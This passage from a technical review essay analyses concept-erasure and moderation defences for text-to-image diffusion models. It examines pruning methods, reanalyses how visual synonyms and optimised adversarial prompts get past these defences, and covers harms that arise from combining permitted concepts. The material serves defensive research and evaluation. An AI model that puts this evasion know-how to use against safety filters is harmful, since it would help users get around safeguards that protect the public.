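A toy model with invented numbers shows how the prompts used for localisation can limit what it finds. The defender wants to remove blood and compares "blood on a floor" with "a floor". The last column shows how the same neurons respond to an indirect description that the defender didn't use.

| Neuron | What it draws | "Blood on a floor" | "A floor" | Difference | "Spilled dark red paint on a floor" |
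|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spatter | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| B | Dark stains | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | Glossy red liquid | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| D | Floors | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The program removes the two neurons with the largest differences, A and B. Suppose a picture looks like blood when A, B and C add up to at least 5. For the named prompt, the total falls from 16 to 2, and the blood disappears. For the paint prompt, half of the total came from C, so it falls from 14 to 7 and the picture still looks like blood.

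The defender could add the paint prompt to the first set. With "a floor" as the matched prompt, C would then have a difference of 6, and the program would mark it too. AEGIS does something similar when it uses visual synonyms to choose attention heads. But C also draws ketchup. If the defender protects ketchup by using "ketchup on a floor" as the matched prompt, C scores about the same on both prompts, so the program doesn't mark it.

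The example applies the third premise of Huang and colleagues' argument to localisation. The parts of the model that explicit prompts use most may not be the only parts that can produce the image.

### Whether pruning reaches further than its prompts

The toy example may understate how well pruning works, because its neurons respond only to the prompt. In a real model, neurons also respond to the partly formed image. If two prompts lead to nearly the same picture, their latents must become similar by the end of generation. In the last steps, the denoiser therefore receives nearly the same input for both prompts, apart from the text embeddings. The parts that turn a red patch into a glossy pool should then be active for both, so pruning the parts found with the prompt "blood" would also affect "red paint".

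Cywiński and Deja's work provides some support for this. They took feature activations from the prediction the model makes with an empty caption, so the prompt's embedding could not directly affect them. A simple classifier could still use those activations to tell which object the model was generating, and it became more accurate as the image took shape. Such features evidently carry information about the picture, whatever words produced it.

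ConceptPrune also seems to affect more than the examples used to choose which weights to prune. When Chavhan and colleagues removed the English springer dog breed, a few related breeds disappeared as well. For nudity, they chose the weights using a single sentence pattern, yet the number of I2P prompts that led to nudity fell from 796 to 47, a drop of 94%, even though the wording of those prompts varies widely. However, ESD achieved a drop of 88% on the same test without locating specific weights, so most of this carry-over does not depend on pruning.

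The argument from shared machinery assumes that a method removes the shared parts, but the method may remove others. ConceptPrune chooses which weights to remove based on the early denoising steps, when differently worded prompts may still be producing different images. It keeps those weights at zero for all 50 steps, so the pruning may also affect later steps, but it never checks which weights matter in those steps.

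The matched prompts create another difficulty, because scoring by difference is meant to spare whatever the concept shares with harmless pictures, and a visual synonym works through those shared features. If the neutral prompt is "a person", the program may mark parts that draw bare skin in general, but it would probably spare them if the prompt were "a person in a swimsuit". Which parts the defender prunes therefore depends on the neutral prompt as well as on the prompts that name the concept.

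The argument doesn't help Interpret-then-Deactivate at all, because that method finishes its work on the embedding before there is any image.

### Neurons that fine-tuning silences but does not remove

Pruning has a better claim to an advantage over fine-tuning when someone uses optimised prompts. Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, investigated why such prompts can bring back a concept that ESD has removed. They compared the activations of each neuron in the original model, $z^*$, with those in the edited model, $\tilde z$, for prompts $c$ that contain the concept:

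$$\rho=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert z^*(c)\rVert_1-\lVert\tilde z(c)\rVert_1\bigr]$$

A high $\rho$ means that ESD made the neuron much quieter. Yang and colleagues call the five neurons with the highest values in each layer "concept neurons". They then replaced each ordinary prompt with an optimised one, $c_{\text{adv}}$, and measured how much the neurons in the edited model changed:

$$\delta=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert\tilde z(c)-\tilde z(c_{\text{adv}})\rVert_1\bigr]$$

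Concept neurons changed more than other neurons in models edited to remove nudity, van Gogh's style and churches. In the sample images, these neurons are active in the original model, suppressed after ESD, and active again with the optimised prompt, which also brings back the concept. ESD had suppressed the neurons without removing the model's ability to use them.

The comparison of averages is weaker evidence than the images. A neuron whose activations vary a lot can have a high $\rho$ and a high $\delta$ simply because its activations have more room to change.

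A neuron with two inputs shows why pruning might help. Suppose the concept's name sets both inputs to 1, and the original weights are 2 and 1, so the neuron's output is 3. Fine-tuning changes the weights to 2 and −2, which lowers the output to 0. An optimised prompt that sets the inputs to 1 and 0 raises it to 2. If pruning instead sets both weights to zero, no prompt can activate the neuron through these inputs, but if it removes only one weight, a prompt can still activate the neuron through the other.

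Yang and colleagues turn this idea into a method called P-ESD. It keeps the original weights and trains a mask that decides which of them to switch off. Each weight $\theta_i$ has a trainable number $m_i$, which starts at 1, and training multiplies the weight by

$$M_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10m_i}}$$

Training lowers $m_i$ wherever switching off the corresponding weight reduces ESD's loss. After training, every weight whose $M_i$ is 0.5 or less is set to zero, and the others return to their original values. For nudity, this removes about 12 weights per million, roughly a hundredth of the share that ConceptPrune removes. Like ESD, the method needs only the concept's name.

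P-ESD blocked nudity more reliably than ESD. It kept the concept out of 95% of cases with ordinary prompts, compared with 80% for ESD. Under two automated attacks, it did so in 86% and 82% of cases, compared with 40% and 39% for ESD. The results for objects were less consistent. For parachutes, P-ESD resisted one attack better than ESD (80% versus 64%) but the other worse (74% versus 82%).

In one control experiment, the team removed 10% of the model's weights purely by size, regardless of the concept, either before or after applying ESD. Both versions also resisted optimised prompts better than ESD alone, so robustness after pruning is not enough to show that a method has found where the model stores a concept. P-ESD did better than both while removing far fewer weights, which suggests that the choice of weights matters as well.

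Pruning can still be undone: a 2026 study found that someone who holds the weights can restore pruned concepts.

### Robustness and image quality

Three of these papers report nudity results both on I2P and under the same kind of automated attack. ESD's score in each paper roughly indicates how strong that team's version of the attack was.

| Method | Nudity on I2P, before and after | Attack success rate | ESD under the same attack | FID, before and after |
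|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | 796 to 47 prompts | 65% | 76% | 14.5 to 16.9, for art styles |
| P-ESD | 817 to 19 detections | 14% | 60% | 14.6 to 13.6 |
| Interpret-then-Deactivate | 743 to 18 detections | 13% | 76% | 14.7 to 14.6 |

ConceptPrune does well on I2P and against fixed sets of optimised prompts, cutting nudity by 85% on Ring-A-Bell and 96% on MMA-Diffusion. It does much worse against the attack in the table, which searches for prompts against the pruned model itself and succeeds about two times in three. Pruning seems to have removed the routes that earlier optimised prompts used, but left others that a new search can find.

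The breakdown by body part may be a sign of incomplete localisation. In Tian and colleagues' tests, detections of female breasts fell from 266 to 0, while detections of male genitalia rose from 7 to 10 and made up most of the remaining detections. For P-ESD, the same two categories fell from 289 to 0 and from 5 to 3. NudeNet makes mistakes and the counts for men are tiny, so the difference may be noise. But it could also arise if the model mostly associates "nudity" with pictures of women and the method finds only the parts of the model that produce that association.

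SAeUron's main results come from a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects, none of them unsafe. Cywiński and Deja took the other methods' scores from the benchmark's creators. The table shows how often each method removed its target and how often a classifier still recognised the styles and objects the method should have kept.

| Method | Target style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Target object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
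|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

SalUn and SAeUron generally do less damage than ESD and UCE, which supports the idea that working on selected parts spares the rest of the model. SAeUron is better for styles and SalUn for objects. *SAEmnesia* reports a 9.22% improvement over the previous sparse-autoencoder method on the benchmark's objects. However, the test prompts always name the target by asking for a given object in a given style, so they can't show whether an indirect description would bring back a removed concept.

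SAeUron held up well when Cywiński and Deja used optimised prompts to recover styles. For objects, its score fell sharply under attack, but they argue that the objects had not returned. Nothing had replaced them in the pictures, so the classifier's labels were mostly random and sometimes matched the missing object. The similarity between the pictures and the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240, which supports this explanation.

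The choice of what to prune also affects image quality. When Yang and colleagues removed whole concept neurons instead of individual weights, FID rose to 17.3, compared with 14.3 for ESD and 13.6 for P-ESD. They suggest that the neurons also helped draw other things. Similarly, when Chavhan and colleagues removed the weights behind one gender so that the model would draw the other, the person sometimes vanished from the picture.

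## How the defences perform when the unsafe concept is not named

Huang and colleagues tested filters, concept edits and four methods that they class as pruning on visual synonyms, which avoid naming the concept. They ran each defence on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the defence's official code and default settings. They chose sixteen defences but left SalUn out of the results because it badly damaged ordinary pictures, with an FID above 120. Chen and colleagues got an FID of 24.7 with SalUn, against 17.8 for their best method, so the settings may partly explain the damage. Safe Latent Diffusion appears at three strengths, so the nudity results have 17 entries. The violence results have 12 because not every defence covers violence.

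These are the shares of pictures that NudeNet flagged for nudity:

| Defence | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | Visual synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 73% | 94% | 98% |
| Safe-CLIP | 26% | 18% | 65% | 49% |
| SAFREE | 13% | 38% | 77% | 44% |
| SafeGuider | 7% | 9% | 22% | 37% |
| AdvUnlearn | 3% | 8% | 1% | 17% |
| ESD | 39% | 58% | 96% | 80% |
| UCE | 18% | 28% | 68% | 30% |
| Receler | 8% | 32% | 4% | 20% |
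| SLD, strong setting | 24% | 67% | 82% | 55% |
| SafeGen | 16% | 4% | 23% | 24% |
| ConceptPrune | 3% | 5% | 19% | 11% |
| CAD | 4% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| SAeUron | 11% | 58% | 64% | 70% |

The table leaves out the two weaker settings of SLD and three other concept-editing methods (FMN, Diff-QuickFix and SDID). These five scored between 71% and 83% on visual synonyms.

At first sight the argument looks strong. Ten of the 17 entries score above 40% on visual synonyms, while only two do so on I2P. Huang and colleagues conclude that visual synonyms "bypass input-space and trigger-specific alignments", by which they mean defences that work on the text and defences that edit a named concept out of the model. (AEGIS, their own defence, scored 3% for nudity and 0% for violence.)

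### Dividing by the unprotected rate

The unprotected model also does much worse on visual synonyms than on I2P. Its rate is 98% on one and 45% on the other, so a defence that removed exactly half of the nudity from both would score 49% and about 23%. It would look twice as bad on visual synonyms, although it had worked equally well. A fairer measure is the share of flagged pictures that the defence removes:

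$$\text{reduction}=1-\frac{\text{rate with the defence}}{\text{rate without it}}$$

For SAFREE on visual synonyms, this is 1 − 0.44/0.98, or 55%. The next table gives the same calculation for the other scores. A negative number means the defence made things worse.

| Defence | Nudity, I2P | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, visual synonyms | Violence, I2P | Violence, visual synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
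| Safe-CLIP | 42% | 31% | 50% | 77% | 92% |
| SAFREE | 71% | 18% | 55% | 85% | 88% |
| SafeGuider | 84% | 77% | 62% | 85% | 83% |
| AdvUnlearn | 93% | 99% | 83% | – | – |
| ESD | 13% | −2% | 18% | 38% | 54% |
| UCE | 60% | 28% | 69% | 77% | 77% |
| Receler | 82% | 96% | 80% | 77% | 74% |
| SLD, strong setting | 47% | 13% | 44% | 77% | 92% |
| SafeGen | 64% | 76% | 76% | – | – |
| ConceptPrune | 93% | 80% | 89% | – | – |
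| CAD | 91% | 94% | 88% | 77% | 82% |
| SAeUron | 76% | 32% | 29% | – | – |
| Average of all entries | 52% | 39% | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Most of the difference between I2P and visual synonyms disappears. For nudity, seven of the 17 entries removed a larger share on visual synonyms than on I2P, and another six fell short by four points or less. On average, Ring-A-Bell's optimised prompts were harder to stop than visual synonyms. For violence, I2P and visual synonyms have the same average.

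For nudity, four defences did clearly worse on visual synonyms than on I2P. Three of them, SAFREE, SafeGuider and AdvUnlearn, work on the text side, where a drop was predicted, and they lost between about 10 and 22 points. Safe-CLIP also works on the text side but gained eight points. For violence, none of the three text-side methods tested lost more than two points. The prediction therefore holds for only some text-side defences, and only for nudity.

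The fourth, SAeUron, fell from 76% to 29%. This looks like the failure that Huang and colleagues describe, in which a method finds the features used by ordinary prompts but misses those used by indirect descriptions. But SAeUron also removed only 32% on Ring-A-Bell and 21% on MMA-Diffusion, so it seems to do poorly on almost anything outside I2P.

The other methods in the pruning group do better than the argument predicts. ConceptPrune chose the weights to prune using only prompts that name the concept, yet it removed 89% on visual synonyms. CAD removed 88%. These two methods and AdvUnlearn have the best results of any earlier defences on visual synonyms. The results fit the idea that the model uses many of the same components to draw similar pictures from different prompts.

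ESD's 80% score on visual synonyms is little evidence about indirect descriptions in particular, because ESD performed poorly on every nudity test set in this comparison and removed only 13% of the nudity on I2P. UCE's 69% is uncertain for a different reason. Its FID was 110, compared with 69 for the unprotected model, so UCE may have removed some of the nudity by damaging the pictures.

For most of the defences, these results support the second premise, that a user can reach the same harm without naming it. Support for the third premise, that what a defence learns from the exposed form doesn't carry over, is patchy, because a defence that did well on I2P usually did well on visual synonyms too. The results don't test the first premise, which is about how people build defences, or the fourth, which would need a test with harmless lookalikes.

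### Counting only explicit nudity

The labels for feet, armpits and bellies could distort this comparison, because a defence might add clothes and still leave an armpit showing. Huang and colleagues publish counts by body part for every entry except SafeGuider, which allows a recount limited to genitals, female breasts, buttocks and the anus.

On visual synonyms, NudeNet found 116 of these parts in the unprotected model's pictures, 6 in AdvUnlearn's, 5 in Receler's and 4 in ConceptPrune's. A picture counts as explicit if it contains at least one such part, so these numbers are also upper limits on the number of explicit pictures. At most 6 of AdvUnlearn's 89 pictures (7%) were explicit by this standard, well below its published 17%. The limit is 6% for Receler, compared with a published 20%, and 4% for ConceptPrune, compared with a published 11%.

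The stricter count also weakens the case that visual synonyms are especially hard to defend against. Of the 16 entries with a breakdown, 11 removed a larger share of the explicit parts on visual synonyms than on I2P. SAeUron is again the big exception, removing 72% of the explicit parts on I2P but only 15% on visual synonyms, where 99 of the 116 remained.

The count still depends on NudeNet's accuracy. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) objects more generally to classifiers like NudeNet because they only label images as harmful or not. An image with most of its nudity removed can get the same "harmful" label as one with none removed.

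Chen and colleagues compared the violence classifier with human labels and found that it often called violent images safe, so they used another model. These misses wouldn't change the percentage reduction if the classifier missed the same share of violent images before and after the defence, but false alarms would. If it wrongly flagged 1% of images, a perfect defence would appear to cut the rate for I2P from 13% to 1%, a 92% reduction, and the rate for visual synonyms from 65% to 1%, a 98% reduction. This effect may explain some of the apparent advantage of defences like Safe-CLIP on visual synonyms.

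### Small numbers and selected prompts

With only 89 visual synonyms for nudity, chance matters. ConceptPrune's 11% is 10 flagged pictures out of 89. A standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) for a share $\hat p$ in $n$ trials is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$. For ConceptPrune this gives 6% to 19%. AdvUnlearn's 15 flagged pictures give 10% to 26%, so the test doesn't reliably show which of the two is better. ESD's interval runs from 70% to 87%, so it is clearly worse than both.

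A few pictures can also change the violence scores on I2P noticeably, because even with 300 prompts, so few pictures were unsafe to begin with. Safe-CLIP cut the number of flagged pictures from about 39 to about 9, a 77% reduction. With three more or three fewer flagged pictures, the reduction would have been 69% or 85%.

The prompts are not a random sample of visual synonyms, although these calculations treat them as one. A single language model produced them all by rewriting harmful prompts, and a different method might produce descriptions that are harder or easier to stop. Huang and colleagues call the 89 and 121 prompts their "final" test sets but do not say how many they discarded. The unprotected model produced a flagged picture for all but about two of the nudity prompts, as one would expect if the team had kept prompts that worked on that model.

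This kind of selection is common. According to *InGuard* (2026), test sets differ in how reliably their prompts produce unsafe pictures, and one of them, Six-CD, keeps a prompt only if at least four of five pictures are unsafe. Dividing the rate of unsafe pictures with a defence by the rate without it doesn't fully correct for this. Suppose every picture has a nudity score, the detector flags anything above 5, and a defence lowers each score by 2. The defence would stop pictures that had scored 6 but not those that had scored 9. A set of reliable prompts probably produces more of the high-scoring pictures.

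Ring-A-Bell is a useful comparison for nudity because its unprotected rate of 94% is close to the 98% for visual synonyms. Eleven of the 17 entries removed a larger share on visual synonyms than on Ring-A-Bell, five removed a smaller share, and SafeGen removed the same share of both. So where the prompts are about equally reliable, the indirect ones were more often easier to stop.

### Whether I2P is a test of named concepts

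To show that indirect wording weakens a defence, a study needs direct wording to compare it with. Huang and colleagues use I2P as the direct wording and call it "explicit", but their background section describes it as a collection that replaces prohibited words with close equivalents. Other researchers also disagree about how explicit I2P is. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it to test implicit prompts, in which the target concept doesn't appear. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it as containing both highly explicit prompts and borderline cases.

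Chen and colleagues labelled the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the I2P prompts. They found that 43.16% of the prompts led to an unsafe picture without being highly toxic, while only 0.72% were highly toxic and led to one. Toxicity is only a rough guide to whether a prompt names an unsafe concept, but the gap is so large that I2P can't serve as a clean set of direct requests.

The similar reductions on I2P and visual synonyms may therefore mean only that defences handle two kinds of indirect prompt about equally well. Huang and colleagues could have tested this better by also running every defence on the original harmful prompts, before the language model rewrote them. That would have kept the rest of each sentence the same and isolated the effect of naming the concept.

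### The test on a newer model

Huang and colleagues also compared AEGIS with four defences on FLUX.1: negative prompts, SLD and two newer methods called EraseAnything and DES. On visual synonyms, nudity rates stayed high under all four, from 67% with negative prompts to 82% with DES, compared with 85% for the unprotected model. Negative prompts reduced nudity by 56% on I2P but only 21% on visual synonyms, as expected when prompts do not name the concept. They did no better on Ring-A-Bell, where the reduction was 20%.

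The defences and the unprotected model may not have been tested on the same prompts. Every nudity score for the four defences corresponds to a whole number out of 67 (SLD's 70.15% on visual synonyms is 47 out of 67), but the unprotected model's 85.39% is 76 out of 89. The unprotected model's 86.32% for violence on Ring-A-Bell is probably a copying mistake, because it is identical to the rate for nudity and doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 235 violence prompts. The FLUX.1 results suggest that older defences transfer badly to newer models, but they aren't reliable enough for fine comparisons between prompt sets.

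### Other tests of the same defences

Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, tested five of the same defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same two kinds of optimised prompt. They too were comparing them with a new method of their own. Their unprotected model had an attack success rate of 80% on Ring-A-Bell and 96% on MMA-Diffusion. These are the reductions that follow from each team's scores for all but SLD, which Huang and colleagues ran at three strengths:

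| Defence | Ring-A-Bell, Huang and colleagues | Ring-A-Bell, Park and colleagues | MMA-Diffusion, Huang and colleagues | MMA-Diffusion, Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 31% | 27% | 75% | 35% |
| SAFREE | 18% | 65% | 48% | 37% |
| ESD | −2% | 43% | 21% | 35% |
| UCE | 28% | 86% | 62% | 57% |

Safe-CLIP's reduction on MMA-Diffusion differs by 40 points between papers, and UCE's on Ring-A-Bell by 58. Comparisons within one paper are safer because every prompt set is tested with the same set-up, but one weak score can still mislead. In the AEGIS paper, SAFREE appears to handle visual synonyms (55% reduction) far better than Ring-A-Bell (18%). The order would be reversed if the Ring-A-Bell figure were the 65% that Park and colleagues measured, or the 87% implied by the SAFREE developers' figures. Huang and colleagues generated their own Ring-A-Bell prompts, so the claim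 that optimised prompts are harder to stop depends partly on how well they did so.

Some independent evidence supports that claim, however. In the assessment by Chen and colleagues, SLD's medium setting removed 65% of sexual pictures on ordinary unsafe prompts but only 3% on Ring-A-Bell, where Huang and colleagues measured 1%. Its strong setting removed 91% on the ordinary prompts and 51% on Ring-A-Bell. Their comparison of explicit and implicit prompts found a small average difference in the same direction as the reductions above.

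*T2I-RiskyPrompt* has 6,432 prompts but is of limited help on this question, because its creators had a language model polish each prompt to state its risk clearly, making the benchmark largely a test of direct requests. A keyword filter cut the share of prompts that led to a risky picture from 79% to 12%, but the researchers had written its keyword list specifically for the benchmark's categories. When the prompts were reworded, metaphorical descriptions often got past a classifier that works on the text's embedding, while invented words got past the keyword list but not this classifier. This agrees with SafeGuider's nudity results, where visual synonyms got through more often than optimised prompts.

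### Categories nobody listed

The same benchmark gives clearer evidence about unlisted harms. One of its filters, an image classifier built to recognise pornography, reduced the share of prompts that led to explicit pornography from 98% to 17%. The share fell only from 68% to 67% for bloody content, and from 74% to 73% for drugs. Users of such a system could ask for blood directly instead of using a visual synonym.

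Park and colleagues investigated whether a defence that lists several categories might cover another one by accident. They wrote 30 unsafe terms for each of seven categories, such as hate, self-harm and violence. They then built a subspace, like the one SAFREE projects away from, using six of the categories, and measured how much of the seventh it contained. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, and $\phi$ is the embedding of a term, the share covered is

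$$\frac{\lVert U^\top\phi\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}$$

If the subspace covers 80% of the average listed term and 40% of the average term from the missing category, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean it covers the missing category as well as the listed ones. In tests, coverage of the missing category stayed far below coverage of the listed ones, and adding more directions to the subspace did not close the gap. The unsafe categories overlapped with one another about as little as unrelated harmless topics did, and much less than groups of dog breeds did.

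This evidence suggests that a list of several harms doesn't provide a general concept of "unsafe" that covers harms not on the list. The measurement concerns only the text encoder, so it applies most directly to defences like SAFREE. It can't establish whether the image network represents different harms more similarly than the text encoder does, a question Park and colleagues leave to future work.

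## Harm from combinations of permitted concepts

An operator can add a missing category to a list of unsafe concepts, but harm that comes from combining permitted concepts is harder to list, because no single concept in the combination should be blocked. A hateful picture might mock worshippers by showing them with a food that their religion forbids. A defamatory one might show a named official pocketing an envelope of cash. Worshippers, food, officials and envelopes all appear in many harmless pictures, so a filter that checks for each one separately finds nothing to block.

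Giving every concept a risk score and adding up the scores doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two religions each forbid one food and allow the other's. An operator wants to block pictures that pair a religion with its own forbidden food and allow the other two pairings. If the religions have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the foods have scores $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the filter blocks any total above $t$, the operator needs

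$$r_1+f_1>t,\qquad r_2+f_2>t,\qquad r_1+f_2\le t,\qquad r_2+f_1\le t$$

The first two conditions together require the four scores to add up to more than $2t$, but the last two require them to add up to $2t$ or less. No set of scores can satisfy both requirements, so the filter needs some information about pairs.

Knowing which concepts are harmful together may not be enough either. A picture of worshippers refusing the forbidden food contains the same elements as one that uses the food to mock them. Text encoders make the two harder to tell apart because, as *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) notes, they often treat a prompt like a bag of words. The embedding then reflects which words are present better than how they relate.

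### Deleting one of the parts

An operator could use concept editing to remove one concept from a harmful pair. With 1,000 permitted concepts, each belongs to 999 pairs, so removing one concept to block a single pair also blocks the other 998 and every picture of that concept alone. When the concept is a group of people, removing it is itself discriminatory, since the model could no longer depict them.

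Deleting a concept can also fail. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, a model that ESD had edited to remove horses stopped drawing them when a prompt named them, but still drew them when a prompt mentioned only things like a jockey, a saddle and a racetrack.

Erasing a specific combination of concepts can still impair a model's ability to draw the parts separately. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that models edited to erase "green broccoli" could not draw a green handbag, whichever of the tested methods was used. Models edited to erase "large bed" could not draw a red clock under any of the methods, even though the two phrases share no words.

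### Erasing the combination and keeping its parts

*Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes COGFD, a method that tries to separate concepts without removing them. It begins with one example of a harmful theme, such as children drinking wine for the theme of underage drinking. One copy of GPT-4 lists the parts (child, drink, wine) and other combinations with the same theme, and a second copy checks the list. In one case the second copy corrected "youth drinks beverage", which would have covered a teenager drinking water.

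COGFD then retrains the model's cross-attention layers. For any prompt $p$, it measures how far the edited model's noise predictions have moved from the original model's:

$$D(p)=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{early steps}}\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,p)\rVert^2$$

For a combination $m$ with parts $c_1,\dots,c_k$, training minimises

$$L=\alpha\,e^{-D(m)}+(1-\alpha)\,e^{\,D(c_1)+\dots+D(c_k)}$$

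with $\alpha=0.1$. The first term falls as the model's response to the combination changes, and the second rises as its response to the parts changes. Before training, every distance is zero and $L=0.1+0.9=1$. If the combination moves by 2 and the parts by 0.05 in total, $L$ falls to 0.014 + 0.946 = 0.96. If the parts move by 0.5, $L$ rises to about 1.50. The first term can never fall by more than 0.1, so an edit that moves the parts by more than about 0.105 in total leaves $L$ higher than it was at the start, however thoroughly it breaks up the combination.

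The sum includes only early denoising steps because those determine which things appear together. Nie and colleagues tested this on combinations of an object and a painting style. Retraining on the first quarter of the denoising process lowered the CLIP score for the combinations from 33.1 to 22.4, while the score for the objects and styles on their own fell only from 31.4 to 29.8. Retraining on the last quarter lowered the combinations' score only to 31.0.

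COGFD still depends on a list of concepts, though GPT-4 supplies most of them. Without the links from combinations to their parts, the score for the parts fell to 25.0. Without the equivalent combinations, the score for the combinations fell only to 27.7.

In a larger test, Nie and colleagues erased 100 object-style pairs, such as a cat in a sketch style, and checked the effect on pictures that shared only the object or only the style. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the shared object or style, for COGFD and four of the five older methods they tried.

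| Method | Shared object recognised | Shared style recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| COGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| FMN | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

SalUn seems to break up the pair mainly by damaging the style and FMN by damaging the object, while ESD damages both. These methods delete part of the pair even when the defender is trying to erase only the combination.

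Evidence on harmful combinations is more limited. Nie and colleagues used 100 combinations for each of ten themes, including underage smoking and Muslims with pork. They trained their method, COGFD, on one combination per theme and had people judge pictures generated from the other 99. COGFD left fewer harmful pictures than older methods in every theme. However, they used GPT-4 both to expand the training combination and to write the test combinations, so COGFD may have trained on close copies of the test prompts.

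COGFD defines a combination as concepts that occur together, however they are related. Its main tests check whether the model can still draw each concept, but not whether it can still draw both in a harmless relation. In one case study, erasing "child and flowers" was meant to stop the model from drawing even a child smelling a flower in a field. Applied to a religion and a forbidden food, the same approach could block an illustration for an article about dietary law as well as a mocking picture.

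In an independent test, however, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, 2026) found that filters, specially trained detectors and concept erasure, including COGFD, gave only limited protection against harmful combinations of concepts in image generators.

### Sets of images that are harmless one at a time

A combination can also be harmful when its parts appear in separate pictures. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies sets of images like those in a social media post. One set shows coloured tablets, a plastic bag and a digital scale, which together suggest drug dealing. The study tests the moderation of finished images, not whether a generator would refuse to make them.

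The team used language models to write harmful scenes in seven categories and divide each scene into several individually harmless images, which Qwen-Image and FLUX.1 generated. They added some sets from existing collections. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the sets, but their verdicts often differed, so two people also reviewed each set, first each image alone and then the whole set. This produced 1,434 harmful sets, which the team matched with the same number of harmless ones. The test used 287 of each.

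Commercial moderation services usually accept one image at a time, so Lv and colleagues joined each set of images into a single picture for them. They gave the general models both the joined picture and the separate images. "Found" is the share of harmful sets that a system flagged (recall), and "passed" is the share of harmless sets that it let through.

| System | Joined: found | Joined: passed | Separate: found | Separate: passed |
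|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 16% | 97% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 90% | 76% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 91% | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| MiShield | 70% | 97% | 92% | 90% |

OpenAI's moderation model missed five harmful sets in six. The three general models did much better, especially when given the images separately, so low recall on joined pictures is partly due to the format. Claude flagged 94% of the harmful sets, but also about a third (94 of 287) of the harmless ones. The three general models had helped to check the data, which may have raised their scores.

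The team trained its own safeguard, MiShield, on the other sets. MiShield is an open model with 8 billion parameters. A larger model first analysed each training set, listing three to five things in each image and explaining how the images were linked and what those links implied. The team shortened each analysis to three sentences and trained MiShield to produce them before giving its verdict. Training raised MiShield's recall on separate images from 45% to 92%, and its overall accuracy reached 91%, compared with 85% for GPT-5.4.

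It is less clear that the sentence about links improved accuracy. Accuracy fell from 91.1% to 90.1% when the team left it out. But according to the paper, this experiment used a smaller base model, and the accuracy reported elsewhere for that model with the complete training is 87.6%, lower than for any reduced version. Either the paper names the wrong base model or the reduced training worked better than the complete training.

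Lv and colleagues also tested MiShield on some categories of harm held out of its training. It was 86.7% accurate, compared with 84.7% for GPT-5.4 and 63.5% for the untrained model. This is evidence that a detector can learn to connect images in a way that carries over to harms it was not trained on, although the held-out sets came from the same production process as the training data.

MiShield missed some harmful content and flagged some that was harmless. It misidentified the tablets and scale as someone packing sweets, and a meat market and some anatomical models as a trade in human remains. Even a modest rate of false alarms would matter on a real platform. If 100 of every 10,000 posts were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, MiShield would find 92 of them and flag about 966 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct.

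The study suggests that checking an image generator's requests one at a time could let through every image in a set that is harmful as a whole. When one prompt asks for the whole combination, the generator's operator has an easier task than a moderator, because the operator has both the prompt and the picture.

### Writing a rule about relations

A list written in advance can still cover combined harm if it includes rules about how concepts relate. For example, one rule can prohibit pictures that demean people by pairing them with something their religion forbids, without naming every religion and every food. The policy-reading classifier of Piao and colleagues could take this rule as input. However, the rule works only if a person or system can judge which pictures break it.

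A judge has to see all the parts together and work out how they relate, which is harder than recognising each part. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,630 captioned pictures. In the harmful examples, the picture and the caption are each harmless alone. One shows banknotes coming out of a machine with the caption "look like a million bucks", which together suggest counterfeiting. A model described both parts correctly but called the combination a harmless joke about money.

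An automatic grader found that the six open models in the study described the picture and the text adequately at least 87.5% of the time, but explained why the combination was harmful only 52 to 76% of the time. When the team replaced harmful captions with harmless ones on the same pictures, the models judged both versions correctly in at most 35% of the pairs. GPT-5.5 did better in the main test, scoring 81 on a scale where guessing gives 50.

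Saha and colleagues asked the models only whether each picture was harmful. A specific rule about relations might have helped by telling the models what to look for. Instructing models to describe the picture and caption separately before considering them together raised the open models' scores by 17.5 points on average but lowered GPT-5.5's by 3.4.

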